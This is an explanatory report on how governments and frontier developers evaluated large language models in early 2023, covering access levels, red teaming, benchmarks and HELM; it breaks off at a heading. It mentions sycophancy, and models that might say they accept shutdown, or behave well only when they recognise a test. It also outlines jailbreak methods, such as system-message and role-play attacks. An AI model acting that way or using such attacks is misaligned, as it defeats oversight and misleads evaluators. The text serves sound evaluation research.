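# What the US and UK governments could do to evaluate frontier AI models in early 2023

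## What does it take to evaluate a large AI model?

Evaluating an AI model means running planned tests of what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. This became pressing for governments as large language models spread. These are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, language. In early 2023, which here means from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to mid-June 2023, the US and UK governments began asking what the most capable of these systems, the frontier models, could do if misused. To find out for themselves, they needed technical staff, computing power, access to the models and testing methods. The leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's two laboratories, already had much of this for their own purposes. Google's laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, merged as Google DeepMind in April 2023.

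The main events of those months were:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI (2022) opened ChatGPT to the public as a free research preview.
- 24 February 2023: Meta, in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), announced a family of language models for researchers.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4. On the same day Anthropic, in *Introducing Claude* (2023), offered its own assistant to customers.
- 29 March 2023: The UK government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.
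- 24 April 2023: The UK government, in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, announced a Foundation Model Taskforce ("foundation model" being a wider term that takes in large language models).
- 4 May 2023: Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House.
- 18 June 2023: The UK government, in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, named the taskforce's chair.

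### From training run to product

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) outlines the two stages in which a developer makes a large language model. During pre-training, a program adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model is good at predicting the next word of a text. The resulting base model continues a passage but does not reliably answer questions. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. For GPT-4, people judged the model's answers, and the training made it more likely to give the kind they preferred, including refusals of dangerous requests. The developer also adds other software around the finished model, such as filters and monitoring, and the public uses the whole system.

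Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour more than its knowledge. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice exam questions, base GPT-4 and the fine-tuned model did equally well on average. A model that declines to explain something may therefore still contain the information, which is a large part of why testing is difficult.

Some testing can begin before the model exists. OpenAI fitted a curve to small models, some trained with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, or compute:

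L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the final loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and C is the compute spent on training. The constants a and b come from the fit, and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy, and a similar extrapolation predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a subset of programming problems. Somebody still has to test the finished model, because loss does not directly measure danger and some abilities did not follow the trend. For example, GPT-4 did well on one reasoning task where earlier models had got worse as they grew.

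*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written in part by staff of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, recommends that developers test weaker models before a big training run, then test the new model at intervals during the run and again before release. It recommends further testing after release because users find new uses and developers keep updating their models. Outsiders can test a model before release only if the developer invites them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month, eventually bringing in more than 50. Anyone not invited, including any government, had to wait about seven months for the release.

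### People, compute, access and methods

An evaluation team needs both subject experts and machine learning engineers. A chemist can judge whether an answer about a toxin is right, and an engineer knows how to get the best performance out of a model. Few people have both skills. OpenAI focused its risk analysis on fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 partly because its outside experts had found the base model hard to use for red teaming, the deliberate attempt to draw harmful or faulty behaviour out of a model. A team without engineers may conclude that a model is weak when the question was badly posed. The team also needs subject experts because it may otherwise believe wrong answers, and GPT-4's wrong answers about weapons often looked persuasive.

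Testers need less compute to use a model over the internet, where it runs on the developer's machines, than to run it themselves from the weights. Willison, in *Introducing LLaMA*, quoted Meta's researchers as saying that the 13-billion-parameter version of their LLaMA model (a parameter is one weight) could run on a single GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, which fill about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the A100, the standard Nvidia chip of the time, held at most 80. Fine-tuning every weight takes several times more memory. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning (2024)* recommends access programmes for academics who have the expertise and independence to examine such models but lack the hardware. This access can substitute for compute, but the developer sets the terms.

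A team with no access to a model can only study a weaker one and guess. Testers also need enough time with the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reported in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. They argued that testers can usually find only the obvious problems in a week or two, because they don't have time to build new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong.

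Evaluation methods were the scarcest resource for everyone. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. In 2023 there were plenty of benchmarks for bias, truthfulness and abusive language, but Shevlane and colleagues noted that very few evaluations of any kind addressed extreme risks. Without a suitable test, even a team with staff, chips and access gets a score that doesn't answer its question. Even a good benchmark can become unreliable if its questions end up in a model's training data. OpenAI found parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests, in GPT-4's training data and left BIG-bench out of its reported results. A tester who couldn't see the training data could easily have recorded a high score and believed it. *The Closing Window (2026)* still lists benchmarks that miss important capabilities among the obstacles for governments.

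### Levels of access

The lowest level of access is the public chat product. A tester types messages and sees what any user would see, which is enough to learn whether the safeguards hold against a determined user. But when the model refuses a request, the tester can't tell whether it could have done what was asked. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on use may keep a tester from collecting enough answers for statistically meaningful results.

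An API removes much of that last obstacle. It lets a tester's program send inputs to the model and receive outputs, thousands of times if necessary, so the tester can measure how often something happens. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, a tester needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A program can run that many in an afternoon, while a person would need weeks of typing. Testers still can't tell whether an input that nobody thought of would trigger a different behaviour.

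Researchers disagree about how much that gap matters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query-only, or "black-box", access as the minimum for an audit, on the grounds that it gives concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves, regardless of its internal workings, and poses less risk than deeper access. Some months earlier, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are too many possible inputs to cover with queries, and that such testing has proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (inputs that get round the safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). The two positions are more compatible than their titles suggest, because a failure seen through an API is real, but a tester who sees none can conclude much less.

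Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through the API. A tester can then check whether someone with a modest set of examples could remove the safeguards or bring out a hidden skill. But the developer may screen the examples, and the tester still cannot see how the model changed internally. OpenAI did not give this option to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that tested early versions of GPT-4 for the ability to copy itself and gather resources, and OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need it. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks (2023)* reports that the released GPT-4, which had been fine-tuned further, completed a few more tasks in a pilot set than the early version did. This is weak evidence that testing without fine-tuning underestimated the model.

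The next level is access to versions without safety training. These include the base model and "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions but have not learned to refuse. Testers can use them to find out what the model can do when safety training doesn't restrain it. When OpenAI's testers asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the early GPT-4 offered to list ways, while the released version declined. Testing these versions doesn't show how the released product will behave, since later training can add ability as well as restraint. A developer can grant this access without handing over the model because, as *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs (2023)* points out, an API can serve a base model too. Charnock and colleagues class helpful-only versions as black-box access and rank them below fine-tuning, so the order of these two levels is open to argument.

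Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model, examine its internals and alter it without asking the developer. A tester can trace which internal activity goes with a behaviour, and can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output towards a chosen failure, which is far more efficient than trial and error. But a tester cannot tell from the weights where a fault came from. Casper and colleagues argue that this requires "outside-the-box" access to the training data, the code and the developer's own test results. They also describe a compromise in which the tester can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy the weights.

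In early 2023 a government could have studied a few large models at this deepest level. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* notes that the access programme for Meta's 2022 model OPT-175B included researchers affiliated with government. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Meta considered requests for the newer LLaMA case by case, including from people affiliated with government, and according to Wikipedia's article *LLaMA* the weights leaked to the public within a week. A government team could have practised its methods on LLaMA but still not have known what GPT-4 could do. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, OpenAI listed LLaMA at 84.2% and GPT-4 at 95.3%.

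### Using, regulating and testing

Governments do at least three things with AI that go by similar names: they use it, regulate particular uses of it, and test general-purpose models. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to sort patients by urgency. The health service, as the user, has to decide whether the tool saves time and is worth the money. A medical regulator has to decide whether it is accurate enough for patients. Neither has any reason to ask whether the underlying language model could help someone make a pathogen, though the same model may also be used in a homework helper and a coding assistant. That question is part of testing a general-purpose model.

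Shevlane and colleagues made this distinction in May 2023. They observed that many governance plans concentrated on risky settings, such as the "high-risk" applications in the EU's draft AI Act, but that a model with dangerous enough abilities could do harm even in a setting that looks harmless. They wanted tools to address both risky settings and dangerous abilities.

The UK taskforce shows how easy it is to confuse these jobs. When it was announced in April, UKAuthority's *Government to set up expert AI taskforce* reported plans for broad adoption of foundation models and an early focus on public services, which is mostly the first job. By 18 June the UK government was calling safety research a key focus, and said that AI companies had promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to models. The taskforce kept its name and its £100 million, but this work would need different people.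 For the same reason, the number of civil servants who "work on AI" is a poor guide to how many could test a frontier model.

### A proposal from 2021

Fifteen months before ChatGPT, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) asked governments to build their own capacity to monitor AI. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic. They complained that companies were deploying AI faster than governments could follow, and that officials learned about it by occasionally convening experts. By contrast, governments use regular inflation figures to manage the economy.

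Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments measure AI systems continuously to track how they change. Governments would test systems already on the market for bias, robustness and dangerous uses. They would also follow research through published papers, benchmark results and the compute used for new systems, partly for early warning of who was about to build something powerful. The proposal was modeled on a 2019 exercise by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found significant differences in performance between demographic groups, but Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results rather than a periodic audit.

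They argued that governments should do the core of this work in-house, partly because officials who set the questions would be more likely to use the answers. The work would also train public servants who could advise other departments, and give government tools it could reuse without depending on outsiders. Contractors could still do part of it. They feared creating a "measurement body" whose findings never reached decision-makers, so they advised starting with small pilots, each tied to a definite policy need. They predicted that if governments did nothing, deployments would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried lawmaking, and private interests would fund the missing measurements and shape them to suit themselves.

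Apart from some confidential sharing about security threats, Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to analyse commercially available systems, and they explicitly did not seek privileged access to companies' internal property. That made sense for face recognition, where the product on sale causes the harm. It suits GPT-4 poorly, because the version on sale refuses requests that an earlier version answered, and because the developer has already decided to release the model by the time customers can buy it. A government that had followed the advice in full would have entered 2023 with better staff and methods but no more access than any other customer. Five years after the proposal, *The Closing Window* goes further and recommends mandatory reports from domestic developers on their models' capabilities, on incidents and on their stocks of hardware.

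## How did the frontier developers test their own models?

The fullest account from early 2023 of how a developer tested a frontier model is OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report released with the model on 14 March. It covers about seven months of work after training ended in August 2022. OpenAI was describing its own product and acknowledged picking the sample answers by hand to illustrate particular harms, so the report is good evidence of what the company did but weaker evidence of how well it worked.

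OpenAI had already run some safety tests on unfinished versions of the model. From August, experts tested it in rounds for dangerous or faulty behaviour, and OpenAI retrained the model or added safeguards between rounds. On 10 March 2023, four days before the release, the company did its own adversarial testing of the version the public would get.

### Automated tests

OpenAI put together prompts meant to draw out each kind of forbidden text, such as hate speech or advice on self-harm. Software classifiers and human reviewers then judged whether the model's answers contained such text. Staff could repeat the test on successive checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, to see whether a change had helped.

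OpenAI reported these results for the released model:

- It complied with requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT.
- It followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as medical questions, 29% more often than GPT-3.5.
- On RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of 100,000 sentence fragments from the web, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5.
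- It scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points higher at not adding invented details to a text that the user supplied.

These comparisons are all with an older model, GPT-3.5, so they combine the effect of the safety work with every other difference between it and GPT-4. Isolating that effect would have required the same scores for an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI mostly did not publish. It did so for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, where accuracy rose from 30% in an earlier version to about 60%. But OpenAI had not checked whether the data for the later stages of training included the test questions.

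The scores also measure only how often the product gives a forbidden answer, not how much harm the answer could do. OpenAI needed people who knew the subject to judge that harm.

### The outside experts

OpenAI chose more than 50 outside testers for their research or professional experience in fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. They used early versions of GPT-4 and versions with unfinished safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that it had probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about.

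Murgia (2023) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* that the experts each spent 10 to 40 hours testing the model over several months, and that most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. For 50 people, that comes to between 500 and 2,000 hours, or at most about one full-time year of work and about $200,000. Either government could have paid for this work, but it could not have bought early access to the model.

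The weapons specialists put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to find obscure public information and explain it to people without scientific training. Longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes, and many answers were too vague to use. Comparing GPT-4 with search engines was sound because it measured what the model added to the tools people already had. But OpenAI did not publish the number of questions or the scores, so nobody outside the company could check the result or repeat the test on the next model.

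In cybersecurity, the experts found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building working attacks on them. It wrote convincing phishing emails when the tester supplied background on the target. One chemistry tester connected the model to a search tool for scientific papers, a chemical catalogue and a program that plans syntheses. The model used these to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, and OpenAI noted that the same steps could work for a dangerous compound.

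The published accounts of the chemistry work seem to conflict. According to OpenAI, testers could not get GPT-4 to engineer new biochemical substances. Murgia reported that Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, had used it to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. Both may be true, since suggesting a molecule is very different from making and testing it. But a policymaker who read only OpenAI's account would have had quite a different idea of the risk from one who read only Murgia's.

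The testers also disagreed about the quality of the exercise. Many who spoke to Murgia thought OpenAI had done a rigorous job, and the security testers saw the model's answers become considerably safer over time. *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (Nathan Labenz, 2023) is much more critical. Labenz, who runs a video software company, says he tested GPT-4 for 80 hours a week for two months. He recalls about 30 participants, of whom half were engaged and most had little skill in writing prompts. He says OpenAI gave them little guidance, and that they repeatedly underestimated the model because their prompts kept it from reasoning step by step.

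This is one person's recollection, published a year later, and OpenAI removed him from the project after he discussed it with a member of its board. He also left in autumn 2022, months before the work ended, which may be why his count is lower than OpenAI's. His complaint about prompting is still serious, because badly posed questions make a model look weaker than it is.

### Safety training and monitoring

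OpenAI used the experts' findings when it fine-tuned GPT-4. It first trained GPT-4 to imitate good answers that human trainers had written. It then used the trainers' rankings of other answers to build a second model, called a reward model, that predicts which answers people will prefer. An algorithm adjusted GPT-4 so that its answers would score higher on the reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

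After RLHF, GPT-4 still gave some dangerous answers, and it also refused harmless requests. An early version would not say where to find cheap cigarettes. To correct both faults, OpenAI had GPT-4 use a written marking scheme to sort answers into categories such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe reply. The training algorithm then rewarded refusals of forbidden requests and replies to harmless ones. OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that looked almost the same, so that GPT-4 would learn to tell them apart.

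OpenAI printed answers from the early and released versions side by side, and in most pairs only the released version refused. But when a tester asked for a way to express hatred of Jews that Twitter's moderators would miss, the early version offered coded phrases, and the released version still produced a hostile sentence about followers of Judaism.

Most of the prompts for this training came from OpenAI's own users, with their consent, and some came from the red teamers. Training on the red teamers' prompts made the model safer, but Shevlane and colleagues warned that a test stops indicating risk once a developer has trained a model to pass it. They suggested that developers and auditors keep some tests private. An outside team with its own unpublished questions would therefore have been useful even to a developer with far more staff.

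OpenAI continued to monitor the model after release. Classifiers flagged suspicious use, human reviewers examined it, and the company could warn, suspend or ban users. Staff also investigated unusual traffic to learn about new kinds of abuse. Nobody outside the company could study real use in this way. The monitoring mattered because the model's safeguards were still easy to get around. One of the most effective attacks used the system message, a field in which a customer sets the model's role, to assign it a hateful point of view. Labenz says that a prompt he wrote as a red teamer, which told the model to act as a hacker and trick people into giving up information, worked on every version of GPT-4 until November 2023.

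### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

Anthropic had published a much larger red-teaming exercise the year before, using crowdworkers instead of experts. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 people in the US, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers talked with an AI assistant and tried to make it say something harmful. At every turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one, which gave the worker two chances to succeed and Anthropic data for training. After each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

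The workers did not know which of twelve models they were attacking. Anthropic had built four types of assistant, each in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters:

- a plain language model with a single example conversation to show it the format;
- a prompted model, with 14 example conversations in which the assistant was helpful, honest and harmless;
- a "rejection sampling" model, which wrote 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that a reward model scored as least harmful;
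- a model trained with RLHF to earn high scores from the same kind of reward model.

The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them successful. The models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, though often because they gave evasive answers. The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones. This surprised the team, because the same prompting had made models noticeably less toxic in earlier tests with fixed questions. A person who can adapt to the model's last reply is evidently a harder test than a fixed list of questions, and a government that had relied on public benchmarks would have missed the difference.

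The best-known result is that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no clear trend. This trend appeared in the harmfulness scores that a reward model assigned to the conversations, and Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to do well on such scores. The finding may well be right, but size made no clear difference in the workers' own ratings, which are the more independent measure.

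People also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Simplifying the ratings to success or failure raised it to 0.49. With so much disagreement about individual attacks, a small difference between two models would mean little.

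The attacks were cheap compared with the twelve models. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, so at those rates the whole collection would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000. Anthropic released the attacks to the public, and any government that studied them would have learned a good deal about insults, discrimination and petty crime, but little about weapons. Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether workers who asked for bomb instructions knew enough to judge the answers. None of the workers tried to get the model to write malicious code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found a type of attack that the public data lacked, in which the user asks the assistant to play a malevolent character.

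Crowdwork on this scale was slow and costly compared with software, so in December 2022 Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write the test questions, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. OpenAI cited the paper for its finding that sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer back to them, can get worse as models grow. Automation lets a small team test far more situations than it could by hand, but many of the questions ask a model what it would do. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that a model may say it does not object to being shut down, but that this is no evidence of how it would behave if it had a real opportunity to prevent it.

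Anthropic brought in biosecurity experts to test its model for risks related to biological weapons. *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, published in July 2023, reports more than 150 hours of this testing over the previous six months, which puts the start at around January. The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring that applied to the public product, and learned to jailbreak the model. Anthropic also developed quantitative tests of the model's capabilities. It concluded that frontier models could sometimes produce detailed and accurate knowledge at an expert level. So one developer had a dedicated programme on a severe danger in early 2023, but it was new and governments could not read about it until the summer.

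### What DeepMind had and what it proposed

DeepMind researchers had automated part of red teaming even earlier, in February 2022, by using one language model to attack another. According to Ganguli and colleagues, the method uncovered offensive remarks about groups of people, personal information and leaked training data. Anthropic's crowdworkers would later find the same sorts of harm by hand.

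By May 2023 the newly merged Google DeepMind was also developing a test for manipulation. Shevlane and colleagues describe a game called "Make-me-say", in which a language model has to lead an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. The game is practical to run many times because it is harmless and has a clear outcome, but getting someone to say a word is very different from persuading them to commit a crime. The project was still under way, and their paper gives no results.

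That paper is easy to misread as a description of how developers worked at the time. Most of it is a proposal. It lists nine dangerous abilities that developers should test for, and the examples of work already under way bear on about four of them:

| Dangerous ability | Work under way by May 2023 |
|---|---|
| Carrying out cyberattacks | OpenAI and its red teamers, on GPT-4 |
| Acquiring weapons | OpenAI's red teamers, on buying certain chemicals |
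| Persuasion and manipulation | Google DeepMind, with "Make-me-say" and related projects |
| Spreading without human control | The Alignment Research Center, on GPT-4 and Claude |
| Deception | No dedicated test named |
| Political strategy | No dedicated test named |
| Long-term planning | No dedicated test named |
| Building other AI systems | No dedicated test named |
| Recognising when it is under test | No dedicated test named |

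The last ability in the table matters when testing all the others, because a model that could tell a test from real use might behave well only during the test. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that researchers would ultimately need evaluations that could rule this out.

They also proposed that developers delay or pause a training run if the results were worrying enough, and that outside auditors examine a model before its release. Industry standards or regulation could set a minimum time for this testing. A separate evaluation team inside each company could report directly to the leadership. The paper called the plan "ambitious" and described the supply of outside auditors as under-developed. Still, people at all three companies had signed it, so a government that wanted a list of tests to build could have started with the paper.

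### How many people did this work?

None of the companies published a count of its evaluation staff. The closest substitute is the list of contributors in the GPT-4 technical report, where OpenAI credited people by task. The names in that list, and in the papers from the other two developers, give these totals:

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: core contributors to evaluation and analysis | 14 |
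| OpenAI: safety and policy evaluations | 24 |
| OpenAI: internal adversarial testers | 62 |
| OpenAI: all three lists, counting each person once | 79 |
| OpenAI: outside red teamers thanked by name | 41 |
| Anthropic: core authors of the 2022 red-teaming study | 11 (of 36) |
| Google DeepMind: authors of the May 2023 paper | 10 (of 21) |

The figure of 79 is far too high as an estimate of evaluation staff. It counts someone who attacked the model for an afternoon the same as someone who did nothing else for months, and many of the names also appear under training or product work. The first two lists contain 32 different people. A reasonable guess is that 15 to 35 OpenAI employees spent a large part of their time on evaluation. Labenz remembers OpenAI as a company of "a couple hundred people" in autumn 2022, so this would have been a substantial share of its staff.

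Anthropic seems to have had about ten people on this work, judging by the core authors, though some of them probably built the models and the software. DeepMind's number is the least certain because its ten authors include people who worked on ethics and policy, and the paper credits only Mary Phuong with leading the "Make-me-say" project. In total, the three developers had perhaps 30 to 60 people on this work, though the true number could be half or double that. This estimate excludes the contractors who ranked and labelled answers.

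Few of these people worked on the dangers that most concerned governments. OpenAI credited only one employee, Sarah Shoker, for red teaming on weapons proliferation, humanitarian law and national security. The rest of the knowledge in those fields came from outside the company. The developers' advantage over a government therefore came more from having the models, engineers who knew them and GPU clusters to run them on than from weapons expertise.

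### Deciding whether to release

OpenAI did not publish a pass mark for any of its safety tests. It wrote that above a "safety critical threshold" a developer should have assurance that a model is safe enough, but it did not say what the threshold was or how to measure it. It described the release of GPT-4 as a balance between limiting risk, enabling useful applications and learning from real use. Labenz says OpenAI would not tell him when he asked whether the model had to meet any conditions before release. OpenAI may have had private criteria, but a government could not have told from the system card what result would have stopped the launch.

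One of OpenAI's studies did address when to release GPT-4. The company worried that releasing a powerful model would push competitors into a race and lower their safety standards, so it recruited forecasters with good track records to estimate the effect. They predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce the danger, as would a quieter announcement. The system card gives no rule for weighing such a forecast against the benefits of release.

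The safety report did not cover image inputs or what customers might do by fine-tuning the model. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* (2023) covered image inputs later in the year, after a trial that began in March with Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind people.

Hiring outside experts gave OpenAI knowledge it lacked, but the company still controlled who tested, which version they saw and what the public learned. Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher and one of the testers, said in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*, two weeks after the launch, that this kind of testing needed to go further. Paul Röttger, another tester, who studies online hate speech, told the technology news site Sifted that developers were getting better at handling known risks but that wider use would reveal unknown ones. Later that year, OpenAI invited experts to join a permanent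 group through its *Red Teaming Network* (2023).

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first formal framework linking test results to required safeguards. Anthropic has since noted that every safety framework from a frontier lab refers to biological risk. The policy did not settle how to test models against its rules, and in October 2023 the company was still warning that reliable evaluations were difficult to build. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* repeats the point.

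## Which evaluation methods were open to people outside the developers?

In early 2023, outsiders could run published benchmarks, use free test software, attack a model through its API, or study the few large models whose weights they could obtain. These methods cost very little compared with training a model, and either government could have used them. They worked fairly well for measuring general knowledge, bias and abusive language, but poorly for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer.

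### Public benchmarks

The standard test of general knowledge was MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes its 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them from free online material, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The tester shows the model up to five solved examples and then a new question with four possible answers. The model gives a probability for each letter from A to D, and the tester takes the most probable letter as its answer.

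Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, so nobody needed a developer's help to run MMLU. The table combines their figures with those OpenAI published for its later models.

| Who took the test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 34.5% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 43.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% |
| Human experts (estimate) | 89.8% |

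The expert figure assumes a top test-taker in every subject, and the team made an educated guess where an exam had no published results.

An average over 57 subjects can obscure large differences between them. GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, which is about what guessing would achieve. Its stated confidence also differed from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points, so testers could not rely on it to identify wrong answers. A more basic limit is that picking one of four answers is much easier than writing a correct procedure or carrying it out. A high chemistry score shows knowledge that is relevant to weapons, but it falls far short of testing whether a model could help someone make them.

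Because the benchmark questions came from the internet, they may be in a model's training data, and a dishonest developer could add them deliberately. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes "cheating" models trained on the test sets of ten public benchmarks, including MMLU.

*TruthfulQA* (2021) describes a smaller, narrower test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, which it may learn from human text. The test's 817 questions, in 38 categories, are ones that some people would answer falsely. The researchers tried their first questions on a model and kept 437, then used that experience to write another 380 without trying them out. The test is good at measuring this one weakness, but it doesn't measure how often a model makes things up in ordinary use, and part of it targets the faults of one older model.

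Scores on the same benchmark can also be impossible to compare. A Stanford team showed an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, five solved examples when testing it on TruthfulQA, although the benchmark's makers intended it for models that see none. The model scored 62.0%, while OpenAI reported about 60% for GPT-4, so an official could not use the two scores to judge whether OpenAI had made progress.

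BIG-bench was the broadest collection of tests. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes it as a "living benchmark" of more than 200 tasks, to which anyone could add a task if they explained why the ability was worth measuring. Its organisers wanted to detect abilities that nobody had predicted and that narrower tests would miss. A government could have contributed tasks. But publishing a task makes it available as training data, and OpenAI had already had to discard its BIG-bench results for that reason.

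### HELM

The best example of what outsiders could do is HELM, which Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published in November 2022. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions. Developers had previously chosen their own tests, and the published results for each model covered, on average, only 17.9% of HELM's main scenarios. The Stanford team raised this to 96%.

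A scenario in HELM is a use of the model, such as answering questions, summarising news or spotting abusive comments, together with a set of examples to test it on. There were 16 core scenarios, all in English. For each one the team tried to measure seven things:

- accuracy;
- calibration, meaning whether the model is right as often as its confidence implies;
- robustness, meaning whether it copes with changes such as typing errors;
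- fairness, meaning whether it does as well when, for example, the text is in another dialect;
- bias in the text it produces;
- toxicity, or abusive language;
- efficiency, or the time and computing the model needs.

The team managed to measure 98 of these 112 combinations. It also added 26 specialised scenarios on subjects including reasoning, the copying of copyrighted books, and disinformation.

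Measuring more than accuracy revealed weaknesses that a buyer would otherwise have missed. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, scored 72.6% on questions about stories, but only 38.9% when evaluators made small changes to the text.

The university team could download the weights of ten models and use 17 others through APIs, most of them paid. Anthropic gave it access to one closed model, and Microsoft and Nvidia gave it access to two more. Even though Google helped to fund the study, the team could not test the best models from two leading laboratories, Google's PaLM and LaMDA and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla.

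Liang and colleagues reported 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario. In total they sent about 17.4 million queries, at a cost of $38,001 in API fees and about 19,500 GPU hours. The costs for individual models varied widely:

| Model | Developer | Access | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Jumbo (178 billion parameters) | AI21 Labs | API | $10,926 |
| text-davinci-002 (size undisclosed) | OpenAI | API | $9,337 |
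| davinci (175 billion) | OpenAI | API | $8,440 |
| ada (350 million) | OpenAI | API | $169 |
| BLOOM (176 billion) | BigScience | Weights | 4,200 GPU hours |
| OPT-175B (175 billion) | Meta | Weights | 3,400 GPU hours |
| Anthropic-LM (52 billion) | Anthropic | Granted by developer | Covered by Anthropic |

The API fees listed for all the models add up to $43,230, which is $5,229 more than the published total. The published total seems to count a $1,743 charge only once, although the list shows it for each of four models from the Canadian company Cohere. Either figure is small for a government. At an assumed rental price of $1 to $4 per GPU hour, the computing would have added between about $20,000 and $80,000. The team ran OPT-175B on eight A100s, and a single server of that size could have done that work in about 18 days. The cost has stayed modest since then. *MedHELM* (2025), a suite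 of medical tests in the same style, estimates at most $11,739 for nine models on 35 benchmarks.

Labor was the larger expense. The paper has 50 authors, nine of them marked as lead or major contributors, and none of the figures above includes their time. The team thanked the model providers for access, support or credits, and named five people at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. A government department with $100,000 could have paid for the computing, but it would still have needed contacts at the companies and perhaps ten people who knew how to do the work.

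The evaluators' skill mattered because small choices in how they presented questions changed the results. OPT-175B scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when the team showed it each possible ending separately, but 30.2%, close to what guessing would score, when it saw all the endings together, as in a multiple-choice exam. No single format was best for every model, so testing them all in the same format can still favour one developer. The team used simple prompts and warned that more elaborate ones, or fine-tuning, could produce different findings.

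HELM's disinformation scenarios were its closest test of serious misuse. The team asked models to write headlines supporting 87 claims about COVID-19 and climate change, such as the claim that COVID-19 was man-made. It also asked for social media posts that would set groups against each other. The largest models wrote realistic headlines, but results for the divisive posts were mixed. The team recommended using trained annotators in future and studying whether such text persuades people. It listed fraud and planning among the subjects it had not covered, and none of the 42 scenarios tested whether models help with weapons or hacking.

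### Open test software

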